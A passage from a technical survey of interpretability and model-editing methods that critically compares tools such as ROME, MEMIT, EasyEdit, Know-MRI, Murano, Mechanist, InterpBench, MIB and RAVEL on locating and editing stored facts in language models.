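where $L = 8$ and $h^L$ is the model's current vector at layer 8. Layer 3 has to supply a sixth of the gap. MEMIT then recomputes the activations, because the change affects everything above it, and asks layer 4 for a fifth of what remains. Layer 8 has to supply all that is left. If the gap is 6 and every layer delivers exactly its share, each one contributes 1.

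The update to each layer's $W_{\text{down}}$ covers all the new facts together:

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys for the new facts, the columns of $R$ are the desired changes for those keys, and $C_0$ is a weighted version of ROME's $C$. A larger weight protects old facts more. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that both editors are designed to preserve old associations while adding new ones, but ROME requires an exact match to the new value, whereas MEMIT finds the best overall fit.

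After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT achieved 96.7% success and 89.7% generality, compared with 21.0% and 19.6% for ROME applied 10,000 times in a row. MEMIT is more practical for editing, but it tests location less precisely because its success shows only that six layers together can store a fact.

### EasyEdit and EasyEdit2

Editors differ in the inputs they need and the results they return, which makes them hard to compare. *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2023) puts ten of them behind one interface. To use a method, the user loads its settings file, which also specifies the model and the layers to edit, then supplies a prompt, a new answer and any test prompts. An `Editor` object converts these into the form the method needs and calls the method's `apply_to_model` function. An `Evaluate` module scores the model before and after the edit. If a method first needs a trained helper network,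 a `Trainer` module trains it. The user can restore the original weights after each edit or let edits accumulate.

EasyEdit adds two measures to the four above. Efficiency covers time and memory. Portability is whether the model can use the new fact in related questions, such as naming the country of a Space Needle that now stands in Paris. These are some of the results for Llama 2 7B, in per cent:

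| Method | What it changes | Success | Generality | Specificity | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One MLP | 92.5 | 87.0 | 99.6 | 57.5 |
| MEMIT | Several MLPs | 92.9 | 86.0 | 99.5 | 60.6 |
| SERAC | An external model | 99.5 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 57.8 |
| IKE | The prompt | 100.0 | 100.0 | 69.2 | 67.6 |

SERAC sends questions about edited facts to a separate model, and IKE puts the new fact in the prompt. Both beat ROME on success and generality without changing the weights that supposedly store the fact. An editor can therefore work and score well without having found where the model stores the original fact. The layers in EasyEdit's settings files are also weak evidence of location, because some come from causal tracing and others from pilot runs that tried several layers.

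Despite its name, *EasyEdit2* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) steers the model during each run and leaves its weights unchanged. One module makes steering vectors, for example by subtracting average activations on unwanted examples from those on wanted ones, and another adds them to the model's activations at an adjustable strength. The toolkit can also combine several vectors and steer by prompt. Users can turn the effect off at any time.

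The main experiments cover safety and sentiment. One method raised Gemma 2 9B's share of positive outputs from 59% to 73%. The paper gives only one factual example, in which steering changes the model's answer about the current US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. Xu and colleagues warn that stronger steering doesn't always improve the result. Because EasyEdit2 changes only activations, researchers who want to test which weights store a fact still need the original EasyEdit.

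### KnowledgeDebugger

KnowledgeDebugger, by Benz and colleagues, makes EasyEdit's methods available through LM-Debugger's browser interface. The user types a prompt, creates an edit with ROME, MEMIT or one of five other methods, and adds it to a queue. The tool applies the edits from left to right, and the user can reorder them by dragging or switch them off individually. The user can also save a run's settings and results to a JSON file, which somebody else can load to repeat the run.

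The tool shows LM-Debugger's lists of top tokens and also the new answer's rank at every layer, even when that rank is far below the top ten. It can also run a causal trace, measure perplexity on a small set of texts, and display the size and denominator of a ROME update. Users can add their own metrics.

In one of the case studies, GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". The first related token to enter the top ten was "Cape", probably the start of "Cape Town", at layer 39. "South" took first place at layer 42. Benz and colleagues then used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany. The edited model answered "Germany", which was already the top token at layer 24.

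They conclude that the model processes the inserted fact differently from one it learned in training. If ROME had only replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one. "Germany" probably appeared earlier because ROME chooses $v_*$ to make it as probable as possible, and so may write a much stronger signal than the original MLP did. Using ROME to insert "South Africa", the answer the model already gives, would test this. If "South Africa" also appeared around layer 24, the early appearance of "Germany" would be due to the editing method rather than the new fact.

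Causal tracing pointed to layer 7 for this prompt, but the edit used EasyEdit's default, layer 17. Editing layer 7 instead gave similar results. At least for this fact, then, a successful edit is not evidence for the traced layer over one ten layers higher.

### Why one edit can break a model

Another case study reproduces a known failure. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) had found single ROME edits that ruined each of the three models it tested. Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica", and perplexity rose fiftyfold. Two similar edits did no damage. One changed a fact about "Sri Lanka", which also begins the prompt but has more than one token, and the other changed a fact about "Germany", a single token in the middle of the prompt.

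Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the fault to ROME's code, which doesn't match its formula. In two places it replaces the averaged key $k_*$ with $k_o$, the key from the prompt without any lead-in text:

$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_o}$$

The two keys are normally similar. But a first token can attend only to itself, and in GPT-2 XL its activations are very different from those of later tokens. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports an average denominator of 0.04 for edits that broke this model, compared with 9.60 for normal edits.

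In the two-dimensional example, suppose $k_o$ is (0.2, 0) instead of (1, 1). The denominator falls from 1.25 to 0.05, and the largest entry of the update rises from 2.4 to 60. The common key (1, 0), whose output should have stayed near (2, 0), now produces (0, 15). Changes of this size affect almost any text the model processes.

The corrected version, R-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout. When Benz and colleagues repeated the China edit with R-ROME, perplexity and the other metrics returned to their normal ranges.

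A model may remain stable after an edit without learning the new fact. Yang and colleagues independently made the same correction and tested it on the edits that had broken GPT-2 XL. Perplexity stayed close to normal, but only 5.19% of the edits succeeded, because the test prompts still began with the subject, which produced the unusual key. Adding random text before the prompts raised success to 100%, though generality was only 17%. A user who repeats the China edit should also check whether the model answers "Antarctica".

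Repeated edits cause further damage. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, R-ROME's success score was 97.9%, compared with 62.4% for the original code. But R-ROME's specificity was 59.5%, compared with 80.6% when each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. MEMIT forgets about a third as many earlier edits as ROME, according to *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), but its specificity also declines steadily. A test of location should use a fresh copy for every edit, so that damage from one edit isn't mistaken for evidence about the next.

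### Does the traced layer predict the best layer to edit?

Meng and colleagues compared averages: over many facts, both tracing effects and edit quality peaked in the middle layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether the two also agree for individual facts. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. They then edited each fact separately at nine layers between 1 and 28. Their main measure was the rewrite score,

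$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises it from 0.20 to 0.92, the score is 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.9.

If tracing finds where a fact is, edits should work better at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in edit success each factor explains:

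| Predictor | Share of variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the edited layer is known, the tracing result for a particular fact barely helps predict whether the edit will succeed. Many facts also traced to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits within the ROME and MEMIT range still changed them.

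Hase and colleagues also tried four other kinds of edit, in case inserting a false answer was the wrong kind for this comparison: making the model give the answer it produces when noise hides the subject, erasing the true answer, strengthening the true answer, and forcing the model to give the true answer despite the noise. They used ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. Tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. It helped most with the last kind of edit, which copies the conditions of causal tracing and has little practical use.

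### Possible replies

Part of the result may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The 0.947 for layer choice probably comes mostly from the failure at layer 28. But a ceiling effect can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with generality and specificity scores, a second dataset, GPT-2 XL and the fine-tuning methods.

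Noise in the traces could also hide a real relationship. Rewording the prompt moves the peak, so one trace may be a poor estimate of a fact's location. But a measurement that noisy would be of little use for choosing where to edit.

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows which activations carry information about the answer, while editing shows where a change can override it. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough signal from one layer could outweigh those from several others. On this view, the traces may be right about how the model normally recalls a fact, but successful edits don't confirm them.

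Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give the strongest support for this view, although they studied truthfulness in general instead of single facts. They used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca 7B. A simple intervention on these heads made the model's answers more truthful and informative than intervening on random heads did. When they instead trained the best possible edit for each set, editing random heads often worked just as well, and both sets came close to the results of editing all the heads. Five of 24 single heads chosen at random were also as effective. A powerful editor can apparently succeed in many places, so its success at one of them is weak evidence of location.

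Results for newer models are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared tracing with edits across layers and found a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working well beyond the layers with large tracing effects. The paper seems to compare layer profiles, as Meng and colleagues did, so even the correlation of 0.98 doesn't show that tracing a particular fact helps to edit it.

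*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers of a Gemma 3 model. Tracing improved success, generality and specificity by less than half a percentage point each, and a finer-grained generality score by about four points. This is some evidence that tracing helps, but the last three layers are a weak baseline.

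Tracing remains a common way to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) edits the six neighbouring layers with the largest total tracing effect, and reports that instruction tuning moved the peak in Qwen3 from layer 8 to layer 14. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B based on a trace, but also scores eight candidate ranges on the same 1,000 facts. Scoring several ranges takes longer than a trace, but it measures edit quality directly. It also helps test the location, because a successful edit at the traced layers is evidence for them only if the same editor does clearly worse at other layers.

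## Running several methods on the same fact

A single edit, trace or list of neurons is weak evidence of where a model stores a fact, so it makes sense to run several methods and compare the results. This is awkward because the methods need different inputs and produce different outputs. The logit lens needs only a prompt, while causal tracing also requires the user to specify which words name the subject. The knowledge-neuron method of Dai and colleagues (KN) needs the correct answer and several phrasings of the prompt. Causal tracing produces a grid of layers and tokens, KN a list of neurons, and Patchscopes a piece of text.

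Three systems run several methods on the same fact. Know-MRI works out which methods can run on a given input, Murano passes the results of one method to the next, and Mechanist has an AI agent choose the methods.

### How Know-MRI matches a fact with methods

In Know-MRI (Liu et al., 2025), each dataset has a list, `support_template_keys`, of the fields its entries contain, and each method has a list, `requires_input_keys`, of the fields it requires. A method is compatible with a dataset if the dataset supplies every field on the method's list.

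Known-1000, a dataset from Meng and colleagues' study, supplies six fields. An entry for the Space Needle would look like this:

| Field | Content | KN | Causal tracing | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `prompt` | "The Space Needle is located in the city of" | | needs | needs |
| `prompts` | Several phrasings of that sentence | needs | | |
| `ground_truth` | "Seattle" | needs | needs | |
| `triple_subject` | Space Needle | | needs | |
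| `triple_relation` | is located in | | | |
| `triple_object` | Seattle | | | |

Liu and colleagues give the list for KN. The other two columns are guesses based on how the methods work. All three methods can run on this entry. If a dataset of maths problems supplied only `prompt` and `ground_truth`, the logit lens would be the only method that could run, because causal tracing also needs a subject and KN also needs rephrasings.

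A match on field names can't show whether the content is suitable. For example, a `prompts` field with only one sentence would satisfy KN's list but give KN no other phrasings to compare. A match also can't show whether the model knows the fact.

Know-MRI includes eleven techniques of eight types:

| Type | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Self-explanation | Asking the model which input words mattered |
| Attribution | Integrated gradients for the input tokens |
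| Embedding | Projection of the embeddings |
| Attention | Attention weights |
| MLP and neurons | KN, causal tracing, FiNE |
| Circuit | Knowledge circuits |
| Hidden state | Logit lens, Patchscopes |
| Space probing | SPINE, which rewrites vectors in a sparser form |

The toolkit supports nine model architectures: BERT, GPT-2, GPT-J, T5, Llama 2, Baichuan, Qwen, ChatGLM and InternLM. Six of its thirteen datasets cover facts, concepts and common sense (Known-1000, ZsRE, CounterFact, PEP3k, 20Q and Concept edit). The others cover bias (Bias neuron data), mathematics (GSM8K and MetaMath), sentiment (IMDb and Emotion) and translation (Opus Books and Opus 100). To add a method, a user wraps it in a function called `diagnose` and lists the keys it needs.

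Users can work in code, where running KN on Known-1000 takes eight lines, or in a browser interface that also accepts free-form input. The interface sends this input to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rewrites it in the expected form. The interface also searches the built-in datasets for related entries. Analysing free-form input therefore depends partly on a closed commercial model, and the user's text leaves their computer. The rewrite may affect the results, since rewording a prompt can change the traced layer and the top neurons. Anyone who wants to repeat the analysis should save the rewritten prompt.

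### Two neuron methods on one sentence

Liu and colleagues demonstrate the interface on Llama 2 7B with a random example from Known-1000, "MacApp, a product created by", which the model should complete with "Apple". These are the top four neurons from the two neuron methods, along with the tokens that each neuron promotes most:

| FiNE | Tokens | KN | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| L18.U327 | "Apple", "apple", "Mac" | L1.U6972 | "elin", "符", "argent" |
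| L31.U3849 | "Harry", "Dick", "Frank" | L1.U4503 | "ederb", "curity", "atos" |
| **L29.U3216** | "Mac", "mac", "Mac" | **L29.U3216** | "Mac", "mac", "Mac" |
| L29.U3893 | "Apple", "Microsoft", "Canadian" | L20.U7356 | "Warner", "Sony", "companies" |

The lists share one neuron, L29.U3216. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, so two random lists of four would share a neuron about once in 22,000 tries. Liu and colleagues see the match as a sign that the two methods corroborate each other and that both find neurons related to the subject.

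Chance is a poor baseline here, though, because the two scores are closely related in late layers. FiNE's score is $w\,u_t$, where $w$ is the neuron's activation and $u_t$ is what each unit of it adds directly to the logit of token $t$. KN's score is an integrated gradient. If one ignores the final normalisation and the few layers still to come, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial P_t}{\partial w} = P_t\Big(u_t - \sum_j P_j u_j\Big)$$

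Both scores are therefore high for a very active neuron that directly promotes "Apple". The main difference is that KN subtracts the neuron's average boost to all tokens. Some agreement is almost guaranteed at layer 29. At layer 1, a neuron can also affect the answer indirectly through some thirty later layers, and KN can detect these effects but FiNE can't. The neurons KN finds in layer 1 may be mistakes or part of the retrieval that FiNE misses. Switching them off would help settle which.

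Liu and colleagues also note that FiNE's neurons are more related to the answer than KN's. This too is largely a result of the method, because FiNE uses the unembedding to choose neurons that promote "Apple", and the tokens in the table come from the same unembedding. The odd fragments for KN's layer 1 neurons are only weak evidence that those neurons are unrelated to the answer, because the unembedding often decodes early layers poorly.

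On the same sentence, causal tracing and integrated gradients both rank "App" as the most influential token. This agreement is unsurprising, because both methods measure the effect of changing the input embeddings, and "MacApp" is the only part of the prompt that identifies the product. The logit lens doesn't rank "Apple" first until the last layer, whereas Patchscopes gets the answer from layer 27. Patchscopes may decode the vector better, or its second run may supply some of the answer.

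The example also limits what any of these methods can show. A model whose training data never mentioned MacApp could still guess "Apple" from "Mac", so the results might reflect a guess rather than a stored fact.

### Neurons for a whole skill

Liu and colleagues used the code interface to look for neurons that support an ability instead of a single fact. They averaged an integrated-gradient score like KN's over all the tokens in an answer and all the examples in a dataset:

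$$\mathrm{Score}(i,l) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{m=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{Attr}_m\big(w_i^{(l)}\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathrm{Attr}_m$ is the neuron's score for the $m$-th token of answer $y$, given the prompt $x$ and the answer's earlier tokens. They applied this to Llama 2 7B with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Emotion, a set of texts labelled by emotion. The sets of located neurons overlapped by 98% on GSM8K and 94% on Emotion.

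The procedure is very consistent, but a neuron that matters for producing almost any text would also be selected every time. A useful control would be to measure the overlap between the GSM8K neurons and the Emotion neurons, which should be much lower if the neurons are specific to a skill.

Fine-tuning is a more direct test, because training the neurons behind a skill should improve that skill more than training other neurons does. Liu and colleagues write that training the located neurons worked better, but one result in their table contradicts this. With the threshold at six standard deviations, training the located neurons gave a score of 44.13 on Emotion, while training the non-located ones gave 49.99. This is only one comparison, but it shows that a method can find nearly the same neurons every time without finding the most useful ones to train.

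### Murano's steps, names and addresses

Know-MRI runs methods side by side. Many experiments instead need to feed one method's results into the next, for example by finding the attention heads with the largest patching effect and then switching off those heads. Murano, which Bayat Makou and colleagues published in August 2026, supports this with three conventions.

- **Steps.** Each operation, such as recording activations, applying the logit lens or patching, is a step. A pipeline runs its steps in the order the user lists them.
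- **Named results.** The steps share one container. Each step declares which names it reads and writes, so `LogitLens` reads `prompts` and writes `logit_lens`.
- **Addresses.** All steps refer to a component in the same way. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` means the query of attention head 3 in layer 5 at the last token.

In the chain above, one step selects the strongest heads and stores their addresses, and the ablation step reads them from the container, so the user doesn't have to translate one library's names into another's. However, only the path-patching step can use the query, key or value part of an address, and some steps still take the layer and module as separate settings. The step library that Bayat Makou and colleagues describe also has no knowledge-neuron method or weight editor, so a user would have to write those steps. Murano accesses models through nnterp and NNsight.

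Users can call `validate()` to check a pipeline before running it, and `run()` makes further checks along the way:

| Mistake | `validate()` | `run()` |
|---|---|---|
| A step needs a result that no earlier step writes | Catches it before anything runs | Catches it just before that step |
| The declared types of two steps don't fit | Catches it before anything runs | Catches an input of the wrong type just before that step |
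| A step writes a value of a different type than it declares | Misses it | Misses it at first, but may catch it when a later step reads the value |
| An address points to the wrong token | Misses it | Misses it |

If two steps write to the same name, Murano only warns that the later value will replace the earlier one. `validate()` also assumes that the container starts empty, so it doesn't suit a pipeline that continues from earlier results. In that case an error in the last step may appear only after hours of computation.

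The problem in the last row of the table is the most worrying for work on facts, because position 3 is valid whether it holds "Need" or "le". Checking names and types can show that the steps fit together, but not that the experiment tests what the researcher intended.

### Mechanist: an AI agent that chooses the methods

With Know-MRI and Murano, a person still decides which results would answer the question. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, hand most of this work to an AI system, released in August 2026. The user supplies a topic. One agent proposes hypotheses, another designs and runs experiments, a third checks the results, and a fourth decides what to revise. The experiment agent chooses from 32 methods in eleven families, each with code, instructions and a description of common failures. The library's notes on the families are a useful guide even for people who don't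 use the system:

| Family | Example | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | Tuned lens | Works only if the vector fits the model's output space |
| Magnitude analysis | Finding highly active neurons | Correlation only |
| Representation and parameter analysis | Steering vectors | Needs a baseline for comparison |
| Probing | Classifier on activations | Shows that information is present, not that the model uses it |
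| Feature dictionaries | SAEs, transcoders | Expensive to train |
| Gradient detection | Integrated gradients | Can miss effects that later layers cancel or amplify |
| Causal attribution | Activation patching | Depends on the replacement value |
| Circuit discovery | ACDC, EAP-IG | Needs a faithfulness test on new inputs |
| SHAP | Scores for input features | Costly, with approximation error |
| Neural feature learning | Main directions in weights and gradients | Relies on an observed match between the two |
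| Multimodal methods | Naming units in vision models | Depends on the list of concepts supplied |

In one case study, Mechanist combined methods to analyse how Pythia 1B handles prompts in which somebody holds a false belief, such as "James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles". The model has to say either where the final really is or where James thinks it is. Mechanist used gradients to rank the model's attention heads and then set the top candidates to zero. Zeroing one head in layer 4 reduced accuracy on James's belief from 0.86 to 0.34. Zeroing three other heads reduced accuracy on the real location from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on James's belief to 1.00. Zeroing random heads changed little.

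The ablations confirm that these heads matter but don't establish what they do. Wang and colleagues describe heads for "personal belief" and "attributed belief". The second result would also fit heads that stop the model from copying the city in the prompt. Without such heads, the model would repeat "Los Angeles", which is right for one question and wrong for the other. Testing a prompt that mentions Los Angeles without attributing a belief to anyone would help distinguish these explanations.

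Wang and colleagues tested Mechanist by giving it the main claim from each of 16 recent papers, without the paper or its code, and having it design and run a test of the claim. They did the same with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and with AI Scientist, an earlier system for automated research. Three human experts and two language models scored all 48 attempts for their use of data, design, execution and analysis. The human experts scored Mechanist between 83.3% and 92.2%, roughly 9–13% higher than Claude Code. These percentages measure the quality of the work, not the share of claims reproduced. Mechanist came first in all nine research topics according to the human experts, but in only five according to the language-model judge. None of the topics was factual recall, although one of them, belief, is close to it.

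People checked less of the rest. Three annotators examined 100 of the roughly 13,000 records in the system's database of research and found over 90% accurate. Only a language model scored the hypotheses for novelty, impact and testability. Wang and colleagues report no human re-check of the four case studies, and one contains a discrepancy that a check should have caught. That study examines how unsafe behaviour passes from a teacher model to a student, and the teacher is Qwen3.5-9B in the main text but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the appendix. This matters because the standard version of the experiment starts both models from the same base.

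Mechanist also retests supported conclusions with other methods, datasets or models. But in the case studies, one language model, Claude Opus 4.7, powered the agents that designed, ran and verified the experiments. If it applies a method wrongly, the agent that checks the work may well make the same mistake. A separate review by GPT-5.4 reduces this risk somewhat. Wang and colleagues recommend using the system together with a human researcher.

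### When agreement between methods is evidence

Suppose methods A and B both select the same neuron, and let $H$ be the claim that this neuron really helps to produce the fact. Bayes' rule gives the odds that they are right:

$$\frac{P(H \mid A,B)}{P(\neg H \mid A,B)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(A \mid H)}{P(A \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(B \mid A,H)}{P(B \mid A,\neg H)}$$

The last fraction is what B adds. Its denominator is the probability that B repeats a mistake that A has already made. For example, let 1% of neurons matter for the fact, and let each method select 80% of those and 10% of the others. When A alone selects a neuron, the probability that it matters rises from 1% to 7%. The effect of B depends on how many of A's mistakes it shares:

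| Share of A's mistakes that B repeats | Probability that the neuron matters |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent methods) | 39% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 80% | 7% |

In the last case, agreement between the methods adds no evidence. In late layers, KN and FiNE are probably closer to this case than to independence. Both methods would mistake the same kinds of neuron for stored knowledge, such as a neuron that promotes the names of all computer companies. One can test for this by rescoring the MacApp sentence with "Microsoft" as the answer. If L29.U3216 still ranks near the top of both lists, it isn't specific to Apple.

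Agreement between a causal trace and a ROME edit can be equally empty, because ROME works at most layers.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they fail for different reasons. The logit lens can pick up information that the model never uses, while patching can push the model into unusual states. Suppose the lens shows that an attention head's output promotes "Seattle" at the last token, and patching in that head's output from a prompt about a Chicago landmark moves the answer towards "Chicago". Neither weakness alone explains both results. The two tests still share a model and a prompt, so repeating them with other phrasings and landmarks would add more evidence than running a third method on the same prompt.

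Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used Murano to re-examine the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, patching ranked the three known heads as the most important for the correct name. Yet replacing the outputs of all three with averages hardly changed the logit difference, from 3.484 to 3.520. The patching test held every other attention head at its normal output, while an ordinary ablation lets later heads respond. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had found backup heads in this circuit that take over when the name movers fail, which could explain the result. Both findings would then be correct, because the three heads normally supply the name but the model can produce it without them.

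## Checking methods against known answers

The backup heads in GPT-2 small would explain why patching and ablation disagreed about the name movers, but there is no known answer to check that explanation against. This is true of any ordinary model, because its mechanisms come from training and nobody designs them. A map of where GPT-2 XL stores the Space Needle's location can be wrong even if it looks convincing and agrees with other maps.

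CircuitKIT's developers used 15 known heads from a circuit that people had found by hand as an answer key. Such a circuit may be incomplete, so the key itself needs checking. Benchmark designers therefore start from something they can control or check, such as the mechanism itself, the effect an intervention should have, or the text a model has read.

### InterpBench: transformers with a built-in circuit

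In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to implement circuits they had chosen in advance. A tool called Tracr could already compile a short program into transformer weights, but most of those weights are zero, so the result does not resemble a trained model. InterpBench trains new models to implement the same circuits as the compiled ones.

Suppose a program first marks which tokens are digits and then counts them. A researcher assigns the marking to one MLP and the counting to one attention head, then trains a new transformer to meet three requirements:

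- It gives the same output as the program.
- If the MLP's activation comes from a different text, the output changes just as the program's would if its marks came from that text.
- If the activation of any unassigned component comes from a different text, the output stays the same.

An earlier training method did not prevent components with no assigned role from contributing to a model's output. When they did, the supposed answer key was wrong. InterpBench has 86 models, 85 based on programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification (IOI).

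Circuit-finding methods give every edge a score. The benchmark evaluates these scores using AUROC, the probability that a random edge from the true circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On 16 models, ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the model's components. Earlier comparisons, based largely on circuits found by hand, had rated the two about equal. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly.

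EAP may have failed partly because of how the models were made. It relies on a single gradient, and Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. The answer key also has limits, because setting unassigned components to zero changes the output, even though replacing them with average values does not.

### MIB: scoring circuits in ordinary models

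*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers submit results to a public leaderboard, which scores them on private test data. The benchmark has two tracks, one for circuits and one for variables inside the model.

The circuit tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours stated in the prompt, and ARC, a set of school science questions. Only ARC tests stored world knowledge, and its multiple-choice format adds other work for the model.

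Since these models have no known circuit, MIB measures the faithfulness $f(C)$ of a circuit $C$ instead, using logit differences. The score is 0 for the empty circuit, with every component replaced, and 1 for the full model. To avoid depending on one circuit size, MIB combines the results for circuits $C_k$ that keep different shares $k$ of the edges:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

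CPR rewards circuits that perform the task well, and CMD penalises any departure from the full model. If a circuit's logit difference is 6.0, the full model's is 4.0 and the empty circuit's is 0, then $f = 1.5$. This raises both CPR, where higher is better, and CMD, where lower is better. Both measures mostly reflect large circuits, since those with 20% to 100% of the edges make up 80% of the area. A method therefore gets little credit for finding an excellent tiny circuit.

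The table gives AUROC on a small model with a built-in IOI circuit (higher is better) and CMD on ordinary models (lower is better). "Counterfactual" means the replacement values come from a contrasting prompt.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 IOI | CMD, Llama IOI | CMD, Llama ARC Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
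| EAP, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, counterfactual | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG on activations, counterfactual | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Patching each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG on inputs, the version described earlier, performs best on average. Information flow routes, the method behind the LM Transparency Tool, did worse than random scores in three of the 11 combinations of model and task. This is another reason to use that tool only to suggest components to test.

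The AUROC column ranks the methods differently. EAP with average values is better than EAP-IG on inputs at finding the known circuit, but has a much worse CMD on GPT-2. One likely reason is that MIB calculates CMD with counterfactual replacements, which favours methods that use the same kind. Patching each edge directly did worse than random on the known circuit, perhaps because its long running time limited it to fewer examples. A single constructed model is too little evidence to overturn the CMD ranking, but it shows that a method with a better CMD isn't necessarily better at finding the correct circuit.

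*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new circuit methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores of four methods and raised CPR for IOI in GPT-2 from 1.85, the EAP-IG result, to 2.43. A CPR of 1 would match the full model, so these circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than GPT-2 does and describe it poorly. Another team removed edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. This matched or slightly improved the best CMD on several tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama its CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner among the methods.

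### Looking for a variable inside the model

In MIB's other track, a researcher writes down the steps the model might follow and looks for the activations that hold one of the intermediate values. In "17+25=", for example, the model might store a 1 to carry. To test this, the researcher replaces the supposed carry activations with those from "30+47=", which has no carry. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

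The baseline methods did no better than chance on the carry variable in Gemma and only slightly better in Llama. Either the methods failed to find the carry, or the models add in some other way. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations because its answer key is a guess about how the models add.

### RAVEL: changing a city's country but not its continent

The test closest to factual knowledge is *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which MIB includes. It covers entities of five types, including 3,552 cities, and lists several attributes for each entity. A method has to find features that control one attribute without affecting the others. Researchers test the method only on facts that the model gets right.

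Suppose a method claims to have found the features for a city's country. The researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city", saves those features, and inserts them while the model reads prompts about Paris:

| Prompt | Normal answer | Required answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in the country of" | France | Japan |
| "Paris is in the continent of" | Europe | Europe |
| "People in Paris speak" | French | French |

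Cause is the share of country prompts that change as required. Isolation is the share of prompts about another attribute that stay the same, averaged over those attributes. The final score is

$$\mathrm{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{Cause} + \mathrm{Isolation})$$

If the swap changes the country in 80% of cases and preserves the continent in 50% and the language in 70%, Isolation is 60% and the final score is 70%. A method that does nothing scores 50%, since it preserves everything. Replacing the entire vector also scores about 50%, because it changes the continent and language along with the country, so only scores well above 50% are meaningful.

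These are the best results across layers for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent:

| What the researcher swaps | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entire vector | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Selected SAE features | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Selected entries of the vector | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| A non-linear version of that search | 89 | 78 | 79 |

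Distributed alignment search trains directions specifically to pass this kind of test, so its lead over SAE features is unsurprising. The features also did worse than plain vector entries, which is a fairer comparison because the same procedure selected both. Chen and colleagues found that features affect facts more than knowledge neurons do, but they measured the damage caused by removing them, whereas RAVEL measures whether one attribute can be changed without changing others, so the two results are compatible.

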